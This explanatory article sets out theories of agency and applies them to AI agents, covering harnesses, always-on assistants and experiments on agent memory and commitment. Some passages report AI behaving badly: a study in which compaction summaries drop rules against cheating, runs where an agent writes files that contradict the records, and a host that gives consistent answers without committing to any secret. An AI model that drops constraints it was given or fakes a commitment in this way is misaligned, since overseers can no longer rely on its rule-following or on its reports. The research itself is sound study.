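# Task-bound and self-maintaining agency in AI systems

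## Agents, tasks and the two ends of the range

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal. Many of the agents in use in 2026 work on a task somebody gives them, such as fixing a fault in a program or booking a flight, then report back and stop. Some newer products keep running between tasks and act without waiting for a request. Living things go further, since much of what an animal or a single cell does keeps it alive.

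Task-bound agency, at one end of the range, is action organised around a given objective, and it ends when the system meets or drops that objective. Self-maintaining agency, at the other end, is action through which a system maintains the conditions it needs to keep operating. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers use the word "agent" for systems at both ends, so it helps to start with what qualifies a system as an agent.

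### Model, harness and loop

An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or change. A robot's environment may be a room, while a software agent's is the files, websites and accounts within its reach. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about or preserve. Some goals, such as keeping a house warm, have no finishing point. A task, such as repairing a boiler, is a narrower piece of work with an objective and a point at which it counts as finished.

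Most of the AI agents discussed here run on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing to take in text and produce more text. On its own, such a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes it as a stateless inference engine that maps a prompt to a response. It becomes part of an agent when engineers place it inside a loop that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it proposes.

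The harness is the software that surrounds the model and supplies its memory, tools, schedule and control loop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word only for the loop that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tools. It treats the log of past events and the sandbox (the closed-off space where the model's code runs) as separate parts. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses the word for the whole scaffold around the model, and this broader sense is more convenient here. The model and the harness need separate names because each contributes to what the system can do. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when developers put it in a better harness, so a claim about what "the model" can do is often a claim about the model and harness together.

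*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as one prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then use that output to try something else. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final message and control goes back to the user.

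### The payroll test

Every program takes input and produces output, so it is hard to say what distinguishes an agent from other programs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten existing definitions of an agent and tested several of them on a payroll program. Under the best-known definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If reading input is perceiving and printing output is acting, the payroll program is an agent, and so is all other software.

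Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude it. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

The payroll program is not an agent, for two reasons. It reads hours and salaries and issues payments, but the payments do not normally change what it reads next. It also lacks continuity, because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. One or both of these reasons rule out most ordinary software. The kind of work a program does makes no difference. Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be.

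Neither ground is conclusive. If the program reads back the year-to-date totals it wrote last month, its output does affect its later input, and only the word "normally" still excludes it. A timer could also start the program every month. Franklin and Graesser raise something close to this when they ask whether a payroll program would satisfy IBM's looser definition if it "called itself on a certain day of the month". Even with both additions, the program seems a poor candidate for an agent. The old totals enter the arithmetic, but nothing in the program compares the result of its payments with a result it is meant to bring about. Franklin and Graesser's definition only hints at this requirement with the word "agenda".

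### The thermostat gets in

A thermostat meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It reads the temperature of a room, switches the heating on if the reading is below a set point, and then reads a temperature that its own switching has helped to change. It runs continuously, and the set point counts as its agenda because Franklin and Graesser allow goals that a designer has built in. They admit that the thermostat qualifies: "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They put it at the low end of agency because it has only one or two senses, a single action and a very simple control structure. They also concede that their class of agents is "too large to be useful as is", and propose defining smaller classes by adding properties such as learning, mobility or the ability to communicate.

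Many readers will feel that a thermostat should not count as an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes a thermostat as merely reacting, with no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. Several authors have written stricter definitions that would exclude it, though not all for the same reason.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) requires an agent to adapt if its actions come to have different consequences. A thermostat fails this test because, if its heater were rewired to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on in the cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, a program whose internal settings no longer change after training is generally not an agent, but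 the process that trained it is.

Foster's definition instead requires four parts, written (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*): a goal specification *G*, a policy generator Π that works out courses of action while the system runs, a memory *M* that persists across interactions, and an interface *E* to the environment, meaning the observations the agent can receive and the actions it can take. Foster excludes software that watches a cluster of computers and restores it to a specified state by a procedure its developers fixed beforehand. Such software is essentially a thermostat. A bare language model doesn't qualify either, because it lacks memory and goals that last from one interaction to the next. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires at least five elements, including some weighing of what matters in the present situation, which a thermostat lacks.

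*Agents and Devices* (2018) suggests why the thermostat in particular will not settle which definition is right. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat a thing as an agent when describing its goals is a good way to predict it. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A Go-playing network is easier to predict from its goal of winning, since a mechanical description of it would be a vast list of numbers. The thermostat's two descriptions, "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally short and predict the same behaviour.

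Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that every verdict of this kind rests on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables to treat as causes of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sends the same output, setting the room to 20 degrees. Nothing in its behaviour refutes the claim that this is its goal. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which may be too strong. They leave open how to select a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, and if that principle works, some frames are better than others. Even if the choices aren't arbitrary, it is hard to deny that the verdict depends on them, and this matters for AI systems. If the system is taken to be a language model alone, it has no lasting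 memory, but if it includes the harness, it may remember a user for months.

A minimal definition of agency requires that a system act in a loop with its surroundings. It leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a thermostat, a bacterium and a program that repairs other programs from one another.

### The two ends, and five cases

In AI engineering, *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction close to the one between task-bound and self-maintaining agents. An "agent in the small" is a system designed to organise nothing larger than a single bounded task. The task's explicit objective directs the work and determines which information is relevant and when the work is complete. An agent that runs for hours and keeps records from earlier jobs is still in the small if all of that serves the current task. An "agent in the large" also attends to conditions that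 outlast any one task, such as a user's preferences or a procedure that has stopped working. Besides preparing a report, for example, it might correct a preference that should govern all future reports.

The persistent agent, Dou and colleagues' second category, maintains a service for somebody, along with the tools and procedures that the service depends on. It does not necessarily keep itself in existence, since a company that pays for the servers may be doing that for it. The category therefore falls short of the far end of the range. Five cases illustrate these differences.

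The **payroll program** reads hours and rates once a month, computes what the company owes each employee, issues the payments and exits. The **thermostat** is a simple household model with one sensor, one switch and a set point that a person chooses.

The **coding agent**, the clearest modern example of task-bound agency, has one bug to fix. A developer describes the fault, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and reports back, following the loop that Bolin describes. In the widely used benchmark SWE-bench, an agent likewise has to resolve a single reported issue in a real software project, and the project's own tests check the repair. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) observes that however long tasks of this type run, each ends when its goal is met.

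The **always-on personal assistant** is more recent. OpenAI launched one, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps monitoring its user's work after the chat window closes. In one demonstration, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery with their prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. OpenAI limits proactive background research to tools that can read but not change anything, and users can require approval for particular actions or block them. On 2 December the company opened the service to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also reports that Dots now send different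 tasks to different underlying models. This matters for drawing boundaries, because the assistant that a user knows by name is not any one model.

The **bacterium** is the only living case, and here it stands for self-maintaining agency. It is a single cell that senses chemicals around it, moves or changes its chemistry in response, and builds and repairs its own body from what it takes in. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) notes that many authors accept bacteria as minimal agents. Franklin and Graesser's definition covers both bacteria and the thermostat.

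### What agency does not settle

Knowing that something is an agent tells us little about how intelligent it is. A language model can answer a hard question in a single response without pursuing anything over time, and a bacterium pursues food without understanding it. Abel and colleagues consider the general relation between agency and intelligence not yet well understood. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all, is a further question. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) acknowledges that theories grounding experience in feedback or self-maintenance must account for thermostats and bacteria. But a system can meet the definitions of agency above whichever theory of consciousness is true.

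A loop alone is usually not enough for moral responsibility. Philosophical accounts typically presuppose an agent that deliberates, according to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025). For AI systems, Ferreira assigns moral responsibility to the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts or, if nobody holds such authority, to the agent's current owner.

The five cases differ in more specific capacities. One is initiation, which means beginning to act without a request from someone else at that moment. Another is internal state, the information a system carries that changes what it does later. Outcome revision means changing later behaviour in response to the results of earlier behaviour. Long-lived operation means running across many objectives and continuing after any one of them is complete. The last is self-maintenance, which the bacterium has and which is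 the hardest to attribute to a machine.

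## Starting action and the source of goals

"Acting on its own" can refer to three things: what triggers an action, who decides that the action is warranted now, and where the goal behind it comes from. A payroll program on a timer counts as initiating its monthly run because nobody asks for the run at that moment, but that standard seems too easy to meet because it doesn't separate the three.

### Trigger, decision and goal

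A clock starts the payroll program. The company's managers decided long ago that staff should be paid on the last Friday of the month, and the goal of paying them is the company's. If a typing error credits one employee with 400 hours in a week, the program pays for 400 hours because it doesn't assess whether this payment should go out.

A personal assistant that monitors household bills may also start on a schedule, and its goal of saving money comes from the user. But nobody has decided in advance whether a two-dollar increase is worth a message that night, so the assistant has to judge that when the bill arrives.

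When a nurse follows a doctor's orders, the order triggers the action and the doctor's treatment plan supplies the goal. But if the patient has become unusually drowsy, the nurse can hold back the sedative and call the doctor. Few people would say that the nurse lacks agency because the goal came from someone else. People can also need an outside trigger to pursue a goal they chose themselves. For example, someone who has freely chosen to train for a marathon may still need an alarm clock to get up and run.

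When a company advertises an agent that acts unprompted, it is mainly describing what triggers the agent's actions. This doesn't establish who judged those actions worthwhile or whose goals they serve.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort everything in the world by its relation to goals. They write their definitions in Z, a notation for specifying programs that rests on set theory, and each level adds one component to the level below:

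- An **object** has a set of attributes, meaning features that something could perceive, and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An **agent** is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
- An **autonomous agent** is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

Luck and d'Inverno's notion of an agent is much looser than Franklin and Graesser's. For Luck and d'Inverno, a coffee cup becomes an agent when someone uses it to hold coffee, because it then serves that person's goal, and it goes back to being an object when nobody has a use for it. They suggest only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one. A waiter who sees a half-full cup on a café table may regard it as an agent still storing a customer's tea or as an object he can clear away.

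Unlike goals, motivations do not describe a state of the environment. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed, which may be an agent's reason for adopting the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to avoid a regress. The cup gets its goal from the person drinking the coffee, who may have a goal from an employer, who may have it from a client. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, and nothing would explain how any of the goals arose. They conclude that some agents must generate their own goals from motivations.

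Luck and d'Inverno's main illustration is a robot that fits tyres to cars on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement, defined in terms of fitting tyres; hunger, defined in terms of maintaining power levels; and self-preservation, defined in terms of avoiding breakdowns. In normal operation the robot generates the goal of attaching a tyre and works through the subgoals. When its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging its batteries. If it is close to overheating from long work, it can generate the goal of pausing until it cools. Luck and d'Inverno count this robot as autonomous because it generates its own goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. They treat autonomy as absolute, so a system either has it or does not.

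### Are the robot's motivations its own?

The regress argument shows only that a chain of adopted goals has to end somewhere. In the robot example, it could end with the factory's engineers, who wanted tyres on cars and wanted the robot to stay in working order so that it would fit more tyres. An engineer could replace the word "hunger" with a rule that makes recharging the goal whenever the battery falls below 20 per cent, and the robot would behave the same way. A power level above 20 per cent is also a describable state of affairs, which a motivation is not supposed to be.

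Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge that they do not address how motivations generate goals. They class ordinary programs as agents without autonomy because programs lack motivations that generate goals, so whether the robot differs from an ordinary program depends on the mechanism they leave out.

It seems that a motivation can belong to an agent even if someone else put it there. People did not choose to feel hunger, and they acquire many of their other preferences from their upbringing. But the robot's case is not quite parallel to an animal's. Evolution produced hunger without wanting anything, so the chain of adopted goals ends with the animal, whereas the robot's chain goes one step further, to engineers who did want something.

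An experiment by Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, falls between the animal and the robot. Shkolnikov simulated a body moving in a virtual dish under a simple controller with twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to approach food. In one version, a built-in guidance signal pointed to where the food used to be, yet the share of time the body spent near food still rose from about 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent. In another, the controllers came to produce a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area, which Shkolnikov had not planned.

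Shkolnikov wrote the rule that food prolongs a controller's life, and accepts that this rule acts as a criterion of fitness for the population as a whole. The designer therefore still influenced the goal of seeking food, although no one wrote that goal into these controllers directly.

Compatibilists would put less weight on the origin of motives. They hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, so they look at how the agent works now. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes this approach to AI. Her conditions include some responsiveness to reasons and, for full agency, continuity over time and a stable personality. A system could meet these conditions with motives that its designers chose. The tyre robot probably would not meet them, since it is not described as able to consider whether one more tyre is worth the risk of overheating.

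The tyre robot's motivations are its own in the limited sense that they operate inside it and select its goals. This is not enough for the regress argument, which concerns where goals originate, because the robot's goals originate in the factory.

### The activation problem

A system can hold a goal for months without acting on it, wherever the goal came from. Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the question of what should turn a goal into behaviour. An agent has to decide whether anything should happen now, when it should happen, and in what form. It might act, ask, send a reminder, keep watching, pass the matter to someone else or deliberately do nothing.

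Ferreira's example is an assistant that picks up three signals in a short interval: a critical warning from a system at the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The warning comes first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the messages can come later. If the messages reported that one of the children was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and the warning would wait or go to a colleague. The signals alone do not determine the order. An assistant that interrupted the user three times would fail even though it had detected every signal.

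Ferreira distinguishes a trigger from a judgement. A trigger rule, such as an alert for every email from the bank, responds to a category of events that someone chose beforehand. A judgement considers the event in light of the whole situation, including the user's commitments, what the user has permitted and what else is going on, so the same event may be urgent one day and irrelevant the next.

The distinction is hard to apply because a long enough list of rules will match good judgement in every case its writers foresaw. The difference shows only in cases they did not foresee. Ferreira's paper reports no experiments, so it does not establish how well any existing assistant handles such cases.

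The activation problem is most pressing when an agent works under a standing mandate. Ferreira defines a mandate as a revocable authorisation that sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug has already decided that the work is warranted, and the agent's authority ends when the work does. But a user who authorises an assistant to look after their correspondence hasn't decided which letters warrant action. The assistant has to decide that for each letter, within limits the user set before knowing what would arrive.

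Ferreira also uses the mandate to define autonomy, and this definition conflicts with Luck and d'Inverno's. For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside, as with a program that learns a game by playing against itself. For Luck and d'Inverno, the tyre robot is autonomous because it generates its own goals. For Ferreira, if the robot qualifies as an agent, it is a delegated agent rather than an autonomous one, because it acts for the factory. People can therefore disagree about whether the robot is autonomous even when they agree on all the facts about it.

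### What always-on assistants do

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) describes Dots, a product with paying users, as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

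Other uses are closer to a long-running request. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a user can give a Dot a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and that the Dot can then flag a price rise and look for a better deal. The user has already picked out the bill as something that matters, whereas in the television example the Dot has to pick out the purchase on its own.

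The triggers vary too. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that Dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. They also act in response to events. According to OpenAI's launch material, which Reynar (2026) quotes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Dots inside the company start investigating as soon as a bug report appears in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The same material describes an early tester whose Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

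In the invoice and television cases, the Dot chooses what to raise and does the preparatory work, while the user decides whether to go ahead with the step that affects other people. Similarly, the Wallet feature described in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Dots therefore have considerable freedom to start looking into things but much less to finish them. It is hard to say how good their judgement is, because these examples are successes that OpenAI selected and don't show how often Dots interrupt users pointlessly, which is the failure that concerns Ferreira.

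Cost also limits initiation. Ortiz asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why Dots had launched only on the expensive Pro plan. Altman answered that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. An assistant has to run to notice anything, so how often it runs is presumably a budget decision as well as a design decision.

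Forlini describes the wider release of Dots as a step in OpenAI's fight with Meta's competing agent, Muse. This rivalry gives both companies a commercial reason to make their assistants more persistent. Reynar counts Meta among several companies arguing that an agent is only as useful as what it knows about the business it serves. This is nearly self-evident for an agent that starts work unasked, since it cannot respond to a missing invoice in an account it cannot read.

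A research system goes a little further than the Dots examples. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that a timer started after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. From then on, nobody gave the agent a task, and it chose its own work from routines the developers had written for patrolling the system and improving itself. A preset policy limited it to inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance, and ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

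### Agents left without a task

Researchers have tried to isolate what an agent itself contributes by giving it no task. A language model can write itself an entire goal in ordinary language, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that do this as appearing to choose their own goals. Experiments can at least establish what these agents do.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. The harness fed the model's output from each cycle back to it as input for the next, and the agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", with no external task and free to do what it wanted.

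None of the 18 agents sat idle, and Szeider sorts their behaviour into three patterns. Seven agents set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent that chose a project spent its ten cycles developing an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, from the first outline to checking the code for bugs. Another agent incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design, and does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

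The agents had no assigned task, but they still received direction from a prompt to explore and, in some runs, from the operator's answers. The agent that tried to predict itself first asked the operator what its purpose was, and the operator told it that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The differences between models are also only suggestive, because each model had just three runs.

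*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study, had a very different result. It placed ten models in folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The folders contained unfinished work that an agent could deal with, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. There were four such settings and four prompts, and each model ran 15 times on each combination of setting and prompt, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want," and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

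With an open-ended prompt, agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent. In 80.3 per cent of these runs, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for the summary, agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, agents stated that they needed an instruction, but the harness gave them no way to contact anyone, so some of the inactivity may have been failed attempts to ask for one.

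Results varied widely by model. Google's Gemma-3-12B never produced anything under the open-ended prompts, while Apertus-8B, a small open model, did so in 90 per cent of runs, though much of its output was boilerplate. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a vague instruction of the sort a manager might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models worked on unfinished business in 3.1 per cent of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older model for this test, did so in 87 per cent, although in 35 per cent of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so the low overall figure is a poor guide to current systems. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also found limited exploration among open-source models given 100 steps and no task instructions.

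The longest of these experiments used a much stronger model. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. There was no score. The agents moved and handled objects by typing commands. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the model's working context, but each agent kept its own notes.

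The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures in cubes and bowled the rock at makeshift pins. Some ran tests of the island's physics and recorded the results. The agents started from identical conditions but developed quite different habits. One never reached a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. Sometimes an agent did nothing. One finished a model of a galaxy, wrote that it was resting, and answered the next few prompts with a single full stop.

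Cloos and colleagues gave these agents a file describing them as curious and easily bored, so their interest in exploring was partly designed. To check the file's influence, they ran five more agents without it. But no file mentioned bowling or galaxies. In the terms used for the tyre robot, the designers supplied something like a motivation and the agents generated the goals.

Agents can also keep acting for reasons that have little to do with goals. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but left the history and available actions unchanged. The agents did not always stop. A half-finished sequence of actions can suggest the next action to a language model even when it has no usable task, so a long run of activity may not show that an agent is pursuing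 a goal.

### Timers, prompts and hunger

In all these experiments, something outside the model kept calling it. Szeider told the agents in their prompt that there were "no external triggers", but the harness called them again at the end of every cycle. Cloos and colleagues used software that sent "Begin" at the start of a session and a prompt to continue whenever the agent stopped. Dots run when a schedule or event triggers them. A sceptic can fairly object that none of these systems initiates anything, since each only responds to a trigger that someone else arranged.

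The usual reply is that organisms respond to triggers too. A swimming bacterium changes direction more or less often depending on the chemicals it detects, and people eat when they feel hungry or when the clock shows noon. If an outside cause ruled out initiation, organisms would not initiate any actions either.

That reply answers the simple version of the objection, but it does not make a timer equivalent to hunger. One useful test is how much of the action the trigger determines. For the payroll program, the timer and the stored data determine everything that follows. A prompt to continue does not determine whether an agent on the island will build, bowl or rest. The variety among the thirteen agents is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and small early differences can grow as an agent builds on its own notes. Better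 evidence would come from sending the same trigger in different circumstances and checking whether the agent acts when there is reason to and holds back when there is not. Kozachek and Srivastava kept events out of their folders so that they could attribute every action to the agent, and they acknowledge that this makes agents that respond to events look less active.

Another reply is that the timer belongs to the system. If the assistant consists of the model and its harness, its schedule is internal. This is a legitimate way to draw the boundary, but the payroll program then includes its timer too, so both initiate action under the definition used here. Unlike the payroll program, the assistant also makes some assessment of whether to act, and the evidence for that has to come from its choices.

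Even so, the bacterium builds and powers the machinery that makes it sense and move, whereas a company runs the server that wakes the assistant and can cancel the schedule. Some philosophers therefore require interactional asymmetry, in which the agent drives the exchange with its surroundings more than they do. A Dot that reads its user's email every hour on OpenAI's schedule would have difficulty meeting that condition, however well it judges which emails matter.

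## Keeping an internal state over time

An assistant that puts off a task until the evening needs some internal state to store that decision. The payroll program has a little state if it reads back last month's totals. A simple thermostat has little beyond its set point and the position of its switch. A swimming bacterium has more, because chemical changes in its receptors let it compare its surroundings with those of a few seconds ago.

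Language-model agents are a harder case because the information they carry can sit in several places, some of them outside the model.

### Where the state sits

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that they are allergic to peanuts, then asks it on Thursday to order dinner. Whether the assistant avoids peanuts depends on whether and where that information was stored.

The model's **weights** are the numbers set during training. All users share them, and running the model does not change them, so they hold general knowledge about peanuts but nothing about this user.

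The **context window** holds the text that the model can process in one call, including standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. In some of Anthropic's models, it holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness assembles this text again for every call, so an earlier message affects a later reply only if the harness includes it.

**Hidden reasoning** is text that many models write before they answer. Some products feed it back into the next turn, and others discard it.

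**Cached computation** consists of intermediate results that the model produces as it reads. A provider may keep them for a while to avoid repeating work when the next request starts with the same text. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) points out that the text and the weights fully determine these results. Deleting the cache therefore loses no information, though recomputing the results takes time.

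**Files and databases** in the harness can last much longer. The assistant can save a line about the allergy on Monday, and on Thursday the harness finds that line and adds it to the context window so the model can choose a safe dish.

A call is one request to the model, and a session is one continuous period of use. A session may cover several tasks or only part of one.

| Where the state sits | After a call | After a session | After a task |
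|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Text in the context window | Survives if the harness sends it again | Survives if the harness saves and reloads it | Survives if the session continues |
| Hidden reasoning | Depends on the model and its settings | Survives only with a saved transcript | Depends on the model and its settings |
| Cached computation | May last briefly | Disappears | Disappears soon |
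| Files and databases | Survive | Survive if the harness keeps the storage | Survive if the harness keeps the storage |

*The Horizon Gap* distinguishes long context, a property of the model, from long-term memory, a property of the system. Even with a huge context window, a system has no useful long-term memory if it keeps nothing from one session to the next.

### Facts, progress and commitments

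The information an agent stores can serve different purposes. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a program to a new database without changing the payments code. The agent might store the location of the tests, which is a fact, that it has converted four of ten files, which is progress, and that it must leave the payments code alone, which is a commitment.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that an intention differs from a belief or a strong desire because it involves a commitment. Someone can want to go to both a concert and a dinner on Friday evening. Once they intend to go to the concert, they treat the matter as settled. They have to work out how to get a ticket, they rule out plans that would clash, and they don't reopen the question without a good reason, such as a sick child.

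On this account, an agent that reads "do not touch the payments code" has a commitment if it plans around that instruction and stops treating edits to the code as an option. Storing the instruction is not enough, because the agent might still weigh it against convenience every time. An observer can check whether the agent's behaviour shows a commitment without deciding whether the model intends anything in the way a person does.

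### The secret number

Asking a chat model to think of a number and keep it secret is a simple test of commitment. A person given the same task might pick 7, and that choice would determine every later answer.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same model state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten, because the instruction to choose had not produced a choice. The models could keep a choice once it was in the context. In another version, Shkolnikov wrote in a particular secret choice, and the models then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the answer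 probability.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model hosting Hangman has access only to the public conversation, and both "lamp" and "lamb" fit its answers so far. The player asks whether the word contains a P. The right answer depends on the secret word, *s*, but the model draws its reply *y* from a distribution π(*y* | *H*, *x*), where *H* is the conversation so far and *x* is the new question. This distribution doesn't depend on *s*, so nothing ties the reply to a word the model supposedly chose earlier.

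The proof seems to hold only if the choice varies from game to game. If a model's weights led it to "jazz" after every opening request, the secret would be stored in the weights and the model could stay consistent, but it would hardly be making a choice.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models in 50 games each. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of several candidates that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when their hidden reasoning was removed between turns, and in 82 to 98 per cent when all of it was kept.

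The same experiment also tested four long-term memory systems, including Mem0 and MemoryOS, which extract and retrieve information from past conversations. They scored between 0 and 14 per cent. They are built to recall what was said in a conversation, and the secret word never appeared in it. A harness that made the model rewrite a short private note every turn scored 76 to 100 per cent and needed about a tenth as much text as keeping all the reasoning.

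Having somewhere to write was not always enough. When the models played a patient with a hidden illness and kept all their reasoning, they scored from 16 to 82 per cent.

Some newer reasoning models have a better chance of keeping an internal state because they keep their reasoning from earlier turns. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the company's programming interface automatically removed earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Context editing* now lists several model lines, including Opus from version 4.5 onwards, that keep reasoning from all turns by default. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the customer's software receives this reasoning in encrypted form and returns it with each exchange. Such a model can hold a secret number if it writes the number in its reasoning and the customer's software doesn't drop that reasoning.

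Consumer products may still fail to keep an internal state over a conversation. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which the assistant had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses at it. In every game, it said it had a number, then contradicted itself between its fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, the assistant said only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that contradicted its earlier answers in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. This was a small test of one product, and OpenAI does not document whether ChatGPT Voice retains its reasoning between turns.

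However, consistent answers would not have proved that a number had been chosen. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never chose one but always gave an answer that fit at least one remaining number. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. In Bratman's terms, the simulated host had settled nothing in advance, but players could not have detected this from its answers.

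### Losing a commitment from the record

Writing a commitment down protects it only as long as the text is kept. When a long task fills the context window, the harness usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what the summaries leave out. One of its tests asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

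Task progress survived compaction much better than the rules did. For the two models with million-token windows that produced informative results, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to reread its own files, whereas the rules existed only in the context.

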